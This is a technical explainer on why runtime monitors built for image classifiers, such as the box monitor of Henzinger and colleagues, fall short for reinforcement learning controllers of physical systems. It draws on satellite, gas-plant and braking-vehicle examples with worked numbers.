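# Safety monitoring of reinforcement learning agents in cyber-physical systems: where monitors built for classifiers fall short

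## Background: learned controllers, physical systems and runtime monitors

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. Examples are cars with automatic braking, robot arms, gas plants and satellites. Engineers call the physical process the plant, even when it is a vehicle. For most such systems, an engineer writes the control rule by hand, often as a short formula with a few constants to tune. In reinforcement learning, a program instead finds the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator that gives it a numerical reward for good results. The trained program is called the agent, and its core is usually a neural network.

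Nobody can check a neural network line by line like ordinary code, and training never covers every situation. Engineers therefore often run a second program beside the network, called a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when the network's output looks unreliable. Many existing monitors come from work on classifiers, which are networks that label one input at a time, such as a photograph. A controller's output, by contrast, moves a machine, which changes what the sensors measure next.

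### The control loop

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful test in orbit of a neural network that controls a satellite's orientation. The test used InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. A gyroscope measures how fast the satellite is turning, and software adds up these rates to estimate its orientation. The network receives 39 numbers, including the error in orientation, the turning rates and its own last command. It returns three torques, one for each reaction wheel (a motor-driven flywheel that turns the satellite one way by speeding up in the opposite direction). The gyroscope then measures the new turning rate, and the loop repeats once a second.

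These parts have general names. The gyroscope is the sensor, the reaction wheels are the actuators, the satellite is the plant, and the network is the policy, the trained function that maps the agent's observations to actions.

The team trained the network entirely in simulation. On its first manoeuvre, on 30 October 2025, it brought all three axes to within 1° of the target after 114 seconds. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a retrained version later met the 1° criterion in all seven trials, while the satellite's standard controller met it in three of seven. The comparison somewhat favours the network, since nobody had tuned the standard controller for high accuracy.

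Reinforcement learning agents already control parts of heavy industry. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several agents directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It reported early savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases. These are the company's own figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes a speed controller trained without the real machine. On the real loader, it followed a varying speed command with a delay of about 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for a conventional PID controller, which corrects according to the present error, its sum so far and its rate of change. A monitor for such a machine has to allow for the delay between a command and the matching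 speed.

### A vehicle that has to brake

The usual mathematical description of the loop is the Markov decision process, which Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) write as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩ in *SMARLA*. An invented example, with illustrative numbers, shows what the five symbols stand for. A vehicle that has learned from experience when to brake approaches a stationary obstacle.

S is the set of states, each a pair (distance to the obstacle, speed). A is the set of actions, which are to hold the speed or to brake at the maximum of 8 m/s². The transition function T gives the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. With ten steps a second, holding 20 m/s for one step brings the vehicle 2 m closer to the obstacle, and one step of full braking reduces its speed by 0.8 m/s. A transition consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state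 that follows. R is the immediate reward, which might be given for every metre of progress until a collision. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so that a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value. With the 0.95 that Djebko and colleagues used for the reaction wheels, a reward 20 steps (20 seconds) ahead counts for about 36% of its value.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A single sensor reading often contains too little information to serve as such a state. The InnoCube network therefore receives two consecutive readings and the last wheel command, which together indicate how the satellite is responding.

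The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward from taking that action there. Braking from speed v at 8 m/s² takes v²/(2·8) metres, which is 25 m at 20 m/s and about 56 m at 30 m/s. At 20 m/s and 26 m from an obstacle, a well-trained agent should have a much higher Q-value for braking than for holding speed, because one more step at full speed leaves only 24 m, which is too short to stop. Suppose the agent trained only at speeds up to 20 m/s and learned to brake 30 m from the obstacle, which leaves 5 m to spare at 20 m/s. If it also starts braking 30 m away when travelling at 30 m/s, it hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s.

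An episode is one run of the agent from a start state to an end state, and its record is a trajectory. An unsafe state is one that breaks a stated safety requirement; for the vehicle, that means a distance of zero with speed above zero. An unsafe episode is one that contains an unsafe state. These definitions follow Zolfagharian and colleagues. They do not count a state as unsafe when a collision is unavoidable but has not yet happened. At a distance of 24 m and a speed of 20 m/s, for example, the vehicle has hit nothing, but no action can now prevent the collision. A monitor that detects only unsafe states would therefore raise an alarm too late to prevent it.

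### What a monitor looks for

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes monitors of a single learned component, which mostly look for unfamiliar inputs, from monitors of the whole system, which check stated conditions on its behaviour. The InnoCube satellite carries a whole-system monitor called the Safety Cage. It compares the satellite's measurements with fixed limits and shuts the network off at once if the satellite turns faster than 20° a second about any axis. The Safety Cage requires no knowledge of the network, but it reacts only after the satellite has crossed a limit. This is acceptable for a satellite that can tumble for a while without harm, but much less so for a car.

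Monitors that try to warn earlier aim to detect different things, which the literature does not always distinguish. Novelty detection means recognising an input that belongs to none of the training classes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a network that knows only cats and dogs, so any label the network outputs is wrong. The braking vehicle example has no classes, so the nearest equivalent is a state outside the training range, such as any state at 30 m/s.

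A changed environment is a broader category than a novel input. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) consider the environment changed when any part of the loop between agent and environment departs from the training conditions. The sensor may give corrupted readings, the actuator may fail to carry out the command, or the plant may respond differently. On a wet road, for example, a vehicle's speed and distance from an obstacle may be familiar, and only its response to the brakes has changed. Both novel inputs and changed environments are called out-of-distribution (OOD), a term that covers anything unlike the training data or conditions.

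Some monitors instead try to predict when the network's output will be wrong. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) equals the correct answer Ω(x), and they argue that a monitor should reject any input outside this scope, whether or not the input is familiar. In an image example that supports their argument, a network labelled 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate change in brightness. A monitor that rejected every altered image and accepted every ordinary one would discard mostly correct answers and miss the errors on about 6% of the ordinary images.

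Violation prediction means estimating, during an episode, the probability that it will reach an unsafe state. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) call this and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection "two distinct goals". They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. A run counted as safe if the pole stayed within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. In many settings, the trajectories became very different from those in training while the safety margin stayed high. Stronger gravity did more harm than changes in the pole's mass, which did little on average. Something similar happened on the InnoCube satellite, whose wheels sometimes ignored commands for up to about 20 seconds after start-up.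 The simulator did not include this fault, but the network still reached its target. An OOD alarm would have correctly detected that conditions had changed, but treating it as a warning of danger would have been a mistake.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to organize the field, divides monitors into three categories. The first checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, the second detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and the third detects model errors. The test case is a network that finds the runway in a camera image. Monitors in all three categories assess whether to trust the network's latest output, and none forecasts where the aircraft is heading.

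### How to measure a monitor

A detector for agents typically returns one anomaly score per step, as in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), where a higher score means stronger evidence that something is wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. AUROC rates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal case scores above a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that set off an alarm at a given threshold, often the one at which the detector catches 95% of abnormal cases. In a control loop running at ten steps a second, a false-positive rate of 1% means about six false alarms a minute. A lower threshold misses fewer abnormal cases but causes more false alarms. Bensalem and colleagues mention the extreme case, a monitor so strict that every input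 triggers a warning, which makes the network safe but useless.

For a moving vehicle, timing matters at least as much. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a fault and the alarm. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the violation it warns of. If the braking vehicle stays at 20 m/s, it covers its 25 m stopping distance in 1.25 seconds, so an alarm with less lead time can make the collision less severe but cannot prevent it. At 30 m/s the minimum is about 1.9 seconds, before any allowance for slow brakes. Zolfagharian and colleagues cite an earlier monitor for self-driving software that identified 77% of safety violations up to six seconds ahead, but "up to" leaves open how many of the warnings came in the last second.

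Scoring detectors on whole episodes can also be misleading. Scores tend to drift during a normal run, often upwards, because the detector's learned model makes larger errors in some phases than in others. If a fault starts at step 167 of 500 and scores after it are compared with scores before it, the drift alone can make the detector look good. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare the faulty run's score at step 300 with the score at step 300 of a clean run from the same random seed. An AUROC computed without such a matched-time comparison can be far too high.

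### Access, and the objection to box monitors

Monitors also differ in the information they require. In the classification that Zolfagharian and colleagues use, a white-box monitor requires the agent's internals, including its architecture, weights, reward function and training data. A grey-box monitor requires the inputs, outputs and training data. A black-box monitor requires only observed inputs and outputs, which they take to include Q-values. Counting Q-values as outputs suits agents whose network computes one for every available action, but the network aboard InnoCube outputs three torques and no Q-values, and the buyer of a finished controller may receive only its actions.

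*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that a monitor which looks only at the inputs is easier to engineer because it is independent of the network, but that this independence also makes it hard to anticipate where that particular network will fail. Unlike the training data alone, values from the hidden layers carry information about what the network has learned.

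The box monitor of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020) records an interval containing the values that each watched neuron took in training, and flags any input that produces a value outside it. In the related-work section of the SMARLA paper, Zolfagharian and colleagues object that this monitor is white-box, so it cannot be used without access to the network's internals, and that it is "primarily designed for classification tasks". They contrast it with their own monitor, which predicts violations from Q-values.

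The objection about access depends on who is doing the monitoring. The InnoCube team has every weight of its network in a file of about 105 kB and could monitor any neuron. The objection about classification is more serious. Dario and colleagues list box monitors among OOD detectors that mostly came from image classification, with very few methods even for the related task of locating objects in an image. The method can still be applied to the braking policy, since anyone with access to its hidden neurons could compute intervals covering their values at speeds up to 20 m/s. It is much less clear that a value outside those intervals would be related to an upcoming collision.

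## How a monitor for a classifier works

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019; published at a conference in 2020) introduced the box monitor, which lets a classifier answer "do not know" instead of choosing one of the classes it learned.

### Building and using the boxes

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers, one per neuron. The monitor watches one or more layers near the output. Engineers build it after training has finished, without changing the network.

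To build the monitor, a designer first runs the training images through the network. For each class, the designer collects the watched layer's output for every image that the network classifies correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images is optional, but it reduced the number of missed novelties in the paper's trials.

The next step splits each class's output vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around k centres. Since the right k isn't known in advance, the program increases it until the relative improvement in the sum of squared distances to the centres falls below a threshold, τ. Clustering is also optional, but a class often occupies several separate regions, and without clustering, a single box around all of them would include the empty space between them.

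For each cluster, the program then records the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges define the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the cluster. Storing a box for d neurons takes 2d numbers, regardless of how many images are in the cluster.

At runtime, the network predicts a class, and the monitor reads the watched layer's output for the same input. The monitor accepts the prediction if that output lies in at least one box of the predicted class. Otherwise it rejects the prediction, even if the output lies in a box of another class. If several layers are watched, every layer's monitor must accept the prediction.

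### A worked example

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and a watched layer of two neurons. There are nine training points in two classes, here called A and B. All nine published results fit the rule

v₁ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂), v₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂).

The inputs of class A are (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.7). They give the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With one cluster per class, the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for v₁ and from 0.45 to 0.51 for v₂. The five inputs of class B give a box from 0 to 0.04 for v₁ and from 0.27 to 0.39 for v₂.

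For a new input, (0.45, 0.55), the watched layer outputs (0.35, 0.465), which lies inside A's box, so the monitor accepts a prediction of A and rejects a prediction of B. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the layer outputs (0.20, 0.42), which lies in neither box, so the monitor rejects any prediction.

Two more inputs show the weaknesses of a box. The input (0.5, 0.61) differs from a training input by only 0.01, but the monitor rejects it because its second neuron value is 0.516, just above the limit of 0.51. If the input belongs to A, this is a false warning. The input (0.6, 0.54) gives (0.312, 0.504), in the upper left corner of A's box, where there was no training vector. The monitor accepts it because it checks each neuron separately, which allows combinations of values that never occurred together in training.

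### What the propositions guarantee

The method depends on the assumption that layers near the output contain high-level information, and that their outputs are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes (Assumption 1 in the paper). Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work to support this assumption but do not test it separately. Where it fails, a novel input can produce the same values as a familiar one and fall inside a box.

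Proposition 1 guarantees that the monitor accepts the network's prediction for every input used to build the monitor, because each box encloses all the vectors in its cluster. Proposition 2 applies only once the boxes have converged, meaning no further input from a known class would enlarge them. A converged monitor accepts every correct prediction, so if it rejects a prediction, the input does not belong to the predicted class.

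Both propositions limit false warnings but not missed novelties. A box large enough to contain every possible output would satisfy both and never raise an alarm. Proposition 2 also requires convergence, which a finite set of images cannot confirm because the next ordinary image may still fall just outside the box. Even a justified rejection does not always mean a novelty, because the network may have confused two classes it knows.

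Enlarging the boxes reduces false warnings but makes the monitor miss more novelties. In the worked example, a box for A that is 20% larger in each direction contains the near miss at (0.388, 0.516). A box twice the original size also contains (0.20, 0.42), the point between the two classes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with five digits known and five unknown, removing all false warnings required enlarging the boxes by 9%. That figure is for one dataset and one division of the classes.

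### The image benchmarks

The experiments tested the monitor on four image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. Each network was trained on only the first k classes and then tested on all of them, so the remaining classes were new to it. With k = 5 on MNIST, for example, half of the digits were new. The value of k ranged from 2 to one less than the total number of classes, and changing the order of the classes made no significant difference. An alarm counted as correct whenever the network's answer was wrong, so the score includes ordinary mistakes on known classes as well as novelties.

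The paper shows the detection rates as bar charts without printing the numbers, and describes the main patterns in words. Watching the last three hidden layers together worked better than watching any one of them when the network was trained on only a few digits, but the last layer was enough when it was trained on many. The paper also tests octagons, which are boxes with extra diagonal limits for each pair of neurons. Boxes on four layers detected more than octagons on one layer, gave fewer false warnings and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Checking an image took less than a millisecond on a laptop.

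The traffic signs were harder because the boxes did not converge well enough with fewer than 1,000 training images per class. The monitor for them therefore used coarser clusters, with every box enlarged by 10%.

They also simulated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes. False warnings disappeared, as Proposition 1 guarantees when a monitor is tested on the images it was built from. The larger boxes still often caught almost as many errors as before.

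### Three related scores

A year before the box monitor, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed recording only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. For each class, their monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images, plus every pattern that differs from one of these in at most γ neurons. In the worked example, it would accept (0.20, 0.42) for either class, because both neurons are on, as they are for some training inputs of each class. On MNIST with γ = 0, the monitor warned about 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of those warnings concerned real errors. With γ = 2, it warned about only 0.6%, and 31.7% of those warnings concerned real errors. Since the network misclassified 1.19% of all images, the monitor caught about 69% of the errors with γ = 0 and about 16% with γ = 2. For stop signs, up to 54.5%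 of the warnings were justified, but the published percentages are consistent with only 6 errors in 11 warnings. Storing the patterns also takes a lot of memory. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of 8 GB on a layer of 84 neurons, of which Cheng and colleagues had monitored only a quarter.

The softmax score requires no extra training. A classifier's last step turns its raw outputs o₁, …, oₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1, using σᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ), and the score is the largest of these numbers. A monitor rejects the prediction when the score is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average score of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to score higher. So the score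 works better for ranking inputs than as a probability. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, showed a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and about 4,000 of them scored above 0.95. Henzinger and colleagues used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 and found that the score performed poorly when the network was trained on few classes. They also point out that a softmax threshold is a special case of their own method, in which a box on the output layer limits only the predicted class's neuron.

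Neurons often rise and fall together, which a box ignores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take this into account with the Mahalanobis distance, which later work also applies to agents. For each class c, they compute the average μ_c of the layer's output vectors f(x). They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. The score is

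M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ].

Apart from the minus sign, the expression in brackets is the squared distance from the class average, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction. The maximum selects the nearest class, and a very negative score indicates an unfamiliar input. The justification for the method is that if every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities take the softmax form. The converse does not follow, so a softmax classifier may well have features that are not Gaussian. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.90 for softmax and 0.94 for the plain distance. Combining several layers and slightly altering each input to raise its score increased the distance method's AUROC to 0.99.

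### What has changed since 2019

The original monitor only accepts or rejects an input, which makes it hard to compare with methods that return a score. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out this limit in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. They also note that the monitor clusters the same long vectors it uses for the boxes, and clustering works badly with so many dimensions. Their criticism that it watches a single layer is not quite fair, since Henzinger and colleagues watched four on MNIST.

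Their version scores an input by either the number of neurons outside their intervals or the total distance outside, and takes the lowest score among the class's boxes. In the worked example, (0.20, 0.42) is outside A's box on both neurons, by 0.10 and 0.03, so it scores 2 by count and 0.13 by distance. The near miss at (0.388, 0.516) scores 1 and 0.006. A threshold can separate the two without resizing the boxes. When the softmax probabilities don't clearly favor one class, an aggregated version averages the scores for all classes, weighted by those probabilities.

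The table lists the AUROC values Yahiaoui and colleagues report for standard image networks. "Far" novelties come from clearly different sources, such as textures or house numbers, and "near" ones resemble the training images. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K are photograph collections with 100 and 1,000 classes. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest stored training vectors.

| Score | CIFAR-10 far / near | CIFAR-100 far / near | ImageNet-1K far / near |
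|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.71 |
| Boxes (distance, aggregated) | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.78 |

Boxes do well here, while the Mahalanobis distance no longer outperforms softmax as it did in 2018. On ImageNet-1K, a method called SCALE, which rescales the network's internal values, does even better, scoring 0.97 and 0.81. Near novelties remain difficult for every method. On CIFAR-100, a box threshold that catches 95% of near novelties also rejects 57% of ordinary images.

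The same experiments are relevant to Assumption 1. On CIFAR-100, adding three earlier layers to the one just before the output raised the AUROC for far novelties from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered it for near novelties from 0.80 to 0.77. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which near novelties share with the training images. These results fit the claim that class information is concentrated near the output.

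Researchers have also applied box monitors beyond classification, with weaker results so far. Dario and colleagues added one to their runway-finding network, following a 2024 study of box monitors for the same family of object detectors. They built the boxes from the features of correct detections only. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The monitor caught about a fifth of these errors, leaving undetected errors in 16.2% of the images. It also rejected correctly processed images, which made up 6.6% of the test set, so most of its alarms were false.

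The monitor did much worse on corrupted images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught failures on only 4.7%. One possible reason is that the monitor examines the features of detected runways, so it has nothing to check when the network detects none. A simple test of brightness, saturation and two other image properties caught every failure under that noise because it rejected every image.

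For regression, where the network outputs a number instead of a class, Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest treating all the training data as a single set. They draw 30 such boxes for a small network with two inputs, but report no detection results for regression. Around the same time as the original monitor, another group independently proposed a single box around all the training outputs of a layer to make formal verification easier, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recount. Engineers first try to prove that no values inside the box can lead to an unsafe network output, and at runtime the monitor checks that the values are inside. If the proof succeeds, the network's output is safe as long as the monitor raises no alarm. This result is stronger than either of the two propositions, but it covers only the output, not what the output then does to a machine.

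Other variants add a verdict or take a different kind of input. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also records the values from misclassified training inputs, so the monitor can also return "uncertainty" as a verdict. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies boxes to language models adapted to a particular subject, to filter out questions on other subjects. It widens each interval in proportion to the spread of the neuron's values in that cluster, and sets the amount so that 95% of the questions on the subject pass.

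### The conditions such a monitor relies on

Henzinger and colleagues name neural-network controllers for cyber-physical systems as a future application. Image classification meets several conditions so easily that papers on monitoring seldom discuss them, but a controller may not meet them.

**Known classes.** Engineers build most of the boxes, activation patterns and averages described above separately for each class. Each training image also has a correct class, so engineers can leave out the images that the network misclassifies when they build the boxes. A box built without classes still works, but it can't be used to compare an input with typical examples of the class that the network predicted.

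The monitor judges each input once and keeps no record of earlier ones. Dario and colleagues state that they treat images independently, although a landing aircraft films a continuous sequence. Henzinger and colleagues mention that in a video, a layer's output moving towards the edge of its box might indicate when to expect a change of label, but they do not develop the idea.

Bensalem and colleagues define a classifier's error as the sum of O(x) over all inputs x that it misclassifies, where O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. The definition assumes that O(x) does not depend on the classifier's earlier outputs. This is reasonable for a digit reader, since misreading one digit does not change the next, but a braking policy's action affects what it observes a moment later.

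When a monitor rejects a digit classifier's output, someone can read the digit by hand, so a false warning does little harm. On the runway task, Dario and colleagues combined their box monitor with checks on the flight conditions and the image. Together these caught about half of the network's errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the network had processed those correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this too many for a safety-critical system. A moving vehicle also needs some command at every step, even when the monitor has rejected the network's.

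## Which assumptions fail when the network controls a physical system

### No classes to fall outside of

A box monitor compares inputs with a network's classes, but a controller has none. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that a sequential decision problem has no single correct answer for each observation, because many policies can be equally good.

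More than one action can be right in the same situation. The braking vehicle needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so at 60 m from the obstacle it can brake at once or hold its speed for up to another 35 m and still stop in time. One agent may learn to start braking at 30 m and another at 40 m, and neither is wrong. Some policies also pick at random among good actions. Their output can "vary greatly from one timestep to the next", according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on monitoring robots. An abrupt change of action is therefore poor evidence of a fault.

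When a policy has only a few actions, a designer can treat them as classes. One set of boxes would enclose the states in which the trained policy braked, and another those in which it held its speed. The computation is the same as for digits, but rejecting a braking action shows only that the policy never braked in a similar state during the recorded runs. Braking may still be right. The data also has no labels for the correct action, which the designer would need to remove the policy's mistakes. The three torques on the InnoCube satellite cannot be grouped this way because they vary continuously.

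Haider and colleagues define out-of-distribution (OOD) data as data from a perturbed version of the Markov decision process in which the agent trained. The perturbation must change the transition function, which describes how the plant responds to actions. A wet road that reduces maximum braking from 8 to 5 m/s² qualifies, since the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 25 m to 40 m. A fault that alters commands before they reach the brakes also qualifies. A noisy distance sensor does not, because the vehicle responds to actions as before.

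*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) divides the cases differently. It calls sensor faults "sensory anomalies" and changed dynamics "semantic anomalies", and uses "generalized" OOD detection for the task of finding either. The wording matters when reading results because a detector that recognises sensor noise may still miss worn brakes.

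The definition also doesn't specify how large a change must be. Haider and colleagues consider only the two extremes. They expect no alarm for a minor perturbation, which leaves the policy's performance intact, but do expect one for a severe perturbation, which degrades it. They acknowledge that a decision process can change drastically without affecting the reward, but set such cases aside. In practice, their definition depends partly on how well the agent performs after the change.

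### The policy produces its own future inputs

The best-known analysis of how a policy's mistakes affect its later inputs comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the probability that the network π chooses a different action from the expert π*, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost J over T steps satisfies

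J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the network encounters the same states as the expert and errs with a probability of about ε per step. After that mistake, it may enter states that no recording covers, where nothing limits its error rate, so every remaining step may go wrong. In a run of T steps, the first mistake can happen at any step and lead to errors on up to T steps, so the expected number of errors can reach about T²ε.

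With an error rate of 0.1% per step and an episode of 500 steps, the network would make an average of 0.5 mistakes per episode if mistakes had no effect on later inputs. If every step after the first mistake also goes wrong, the average is about 107. The bound allows up to 250.

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and Ross and colleagues also show when the cost is lower. If the network has error rate ε on the states it visits itself, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total additional cost is at most uTε. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the additional cost grows only in proportion to T. For the braking vehicle, holding speed for one step too many adds no cost at 60 m but makes a collision unavoidable at 26 m. Since u is the largest such cost over all the states visited, a policy that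 often drives close to its braking limit has a large u. In the worst case, u grows with T and the bound is again quadratic.

An agent that learns by trial and error experiences the results of its own mistakes during training, so the quadratic bound does not directly describe it. The linear bound is the better guide as long as the plant behaves as it did in training. If the plant changes, the policy may again enter states that training did not cover, and the reasoning behind the quadratic bound then applies.

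Even for imitation, the network's shortfall in reward relative to the expert need not grow quadratically with the episode length T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse networks trained with the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every time step, and the candidate policies include the expert's, the shortfall grows only linearly with T, and does not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed range. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the shortfall. The older quadratic bound still holds for a given per-step error, but their analysis avoids it by limiting the error over whole trajectories.

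Errors are harder to control when actions vary continuously, as torques and steering angles do. The favourable results require the network to reproduce the expert's exact action with high probability. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this is unattainable in this setting. The paper constructs stable systems, meaning that disturbances die out exponentially fast, in which any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in operation that is exponentially larger, as a function of T, than its error on the expert's states. In a simulation of one such system, sending no command at all eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. The theorem also covers offline reinforcement learning from expert recordings, where the agent never tries anything itself. However, the theorem concerns specially constructed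 systems, and the problem can disappear when the policy plans several actions at a time or when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

A monitor's detection rate on recorded episodes holds only for the states in those recordings. The policy reaches other states when the plant changes or the monitor intervenes.

### Faults that leave every reading ordinary

Classifier monitors check for unusual inputs, but some faults produce none. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues simulate a delay fault by replacing each reading in a recorded episode with the reading from up to ten steps earlier. Every replacement is a state from a normal run, so a detector that judges states one by one cannot detect the fault. The recorded actions are not shifted, so each action is paired with a state that is too old. Only a detector that compares readings with actions or with earlier readings can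 detect this mismatch.

Mittag and colleagues altered only the recording, so the policy never acted on a late reading, as it would on a real vehicle. Suppose the braking vehicle's readings arrive five steps (half a second) late. At 20 m/s, the sensor shows 30 m when the obstacle is 20 m away. The policy starts braking as usual and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. During the five steps after the brake command, the readings still show 20 m/s, while the distance falls from 28 m to 20 m. In a normal run, the vehicle would have slowed to about 15.5 m/s by the 20 m mark. A monitor with separate limits for distance and speed accepts all these readings, but one that checks the two together could flag them.

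A fault often leads to unusual states once the policy reacts to it, unless the policy is good enough to compensate. In one of Haider and colleagues' tests, a policy balancing a pole on a cart countered even strong disturbances and kept the system within states encountered in training.

Worn brakes could have the same effect on a vehicle that slows down gently. Suppose its policy aims for an average deceleration of 4 m/s² by braking at the full 8 m/s² in half of the steps. If wear reduces the maximum to 6 m/s², a policy that corrects for its speed will brake in two thirds of the steps. Distance and speed pass through the same values as before. The fault shows only in the individual braking steps, each of which now reduces speed by 0.6 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s. The driver learns of it when an emergency stop from 20 m/s takes 33 m instead of 25 m.

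A monitor of single observations checks how common a state s is, but this fault changes the probability of the next state s′ given s and the action a. Mittag and colleagues therefore argue that a detector for agents should evaluate whole transitions (s, a, s′).

Classifier-style methods can still be useful here if the designer gives them transitions as inputs. Haider and colleagues did this with a nearest-neighbour detector and found that it helped somewhat. Boxes could also work if the designer chooses the right quantities. A box with separate limits for the speed before and after a step would miss worn brakes, because both speeds are ordinary. A box for the change in speed would also miss them if it covered all actions, because changes in training ranged from −0.8 to 0 m/s. A separate box for braking steps would catch them, because braking in training changed the speed by −0.8 m/s, give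 or take sensor noise, and worn brakes change it by only −0.6 m/s. Treating actions as classes is therefore more useful for transitions than for single states.

A person who deliberately interferes with a system may also keep its observations plausible.

### Familiar states from which a crash is certain

A monitor that detects everything unfamiliar may still miss danger. Suppose this time that the braking vehicle trained at speeds of up to 30 m/s and that the finished policy always stops with 5 m to spare. Its recorded states then cover distances from 5 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. A single box around these ranges accepts the state (10 m, 30 m/s), because each value is within the recorded limits. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 56 m, so the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 27 m/s even if it brakes at once. In about 16% of the box's area, no action can prevent a collision.

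The box includes high speeds at short distances, although the vehicle was always slow at short distances in the recorded runs. Clustering the data and drawing a separate box around each cluster reduces this problem. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* gives a small example in which splitting five points into two clusters produces boxes that cover 28% of the cells in the original box.

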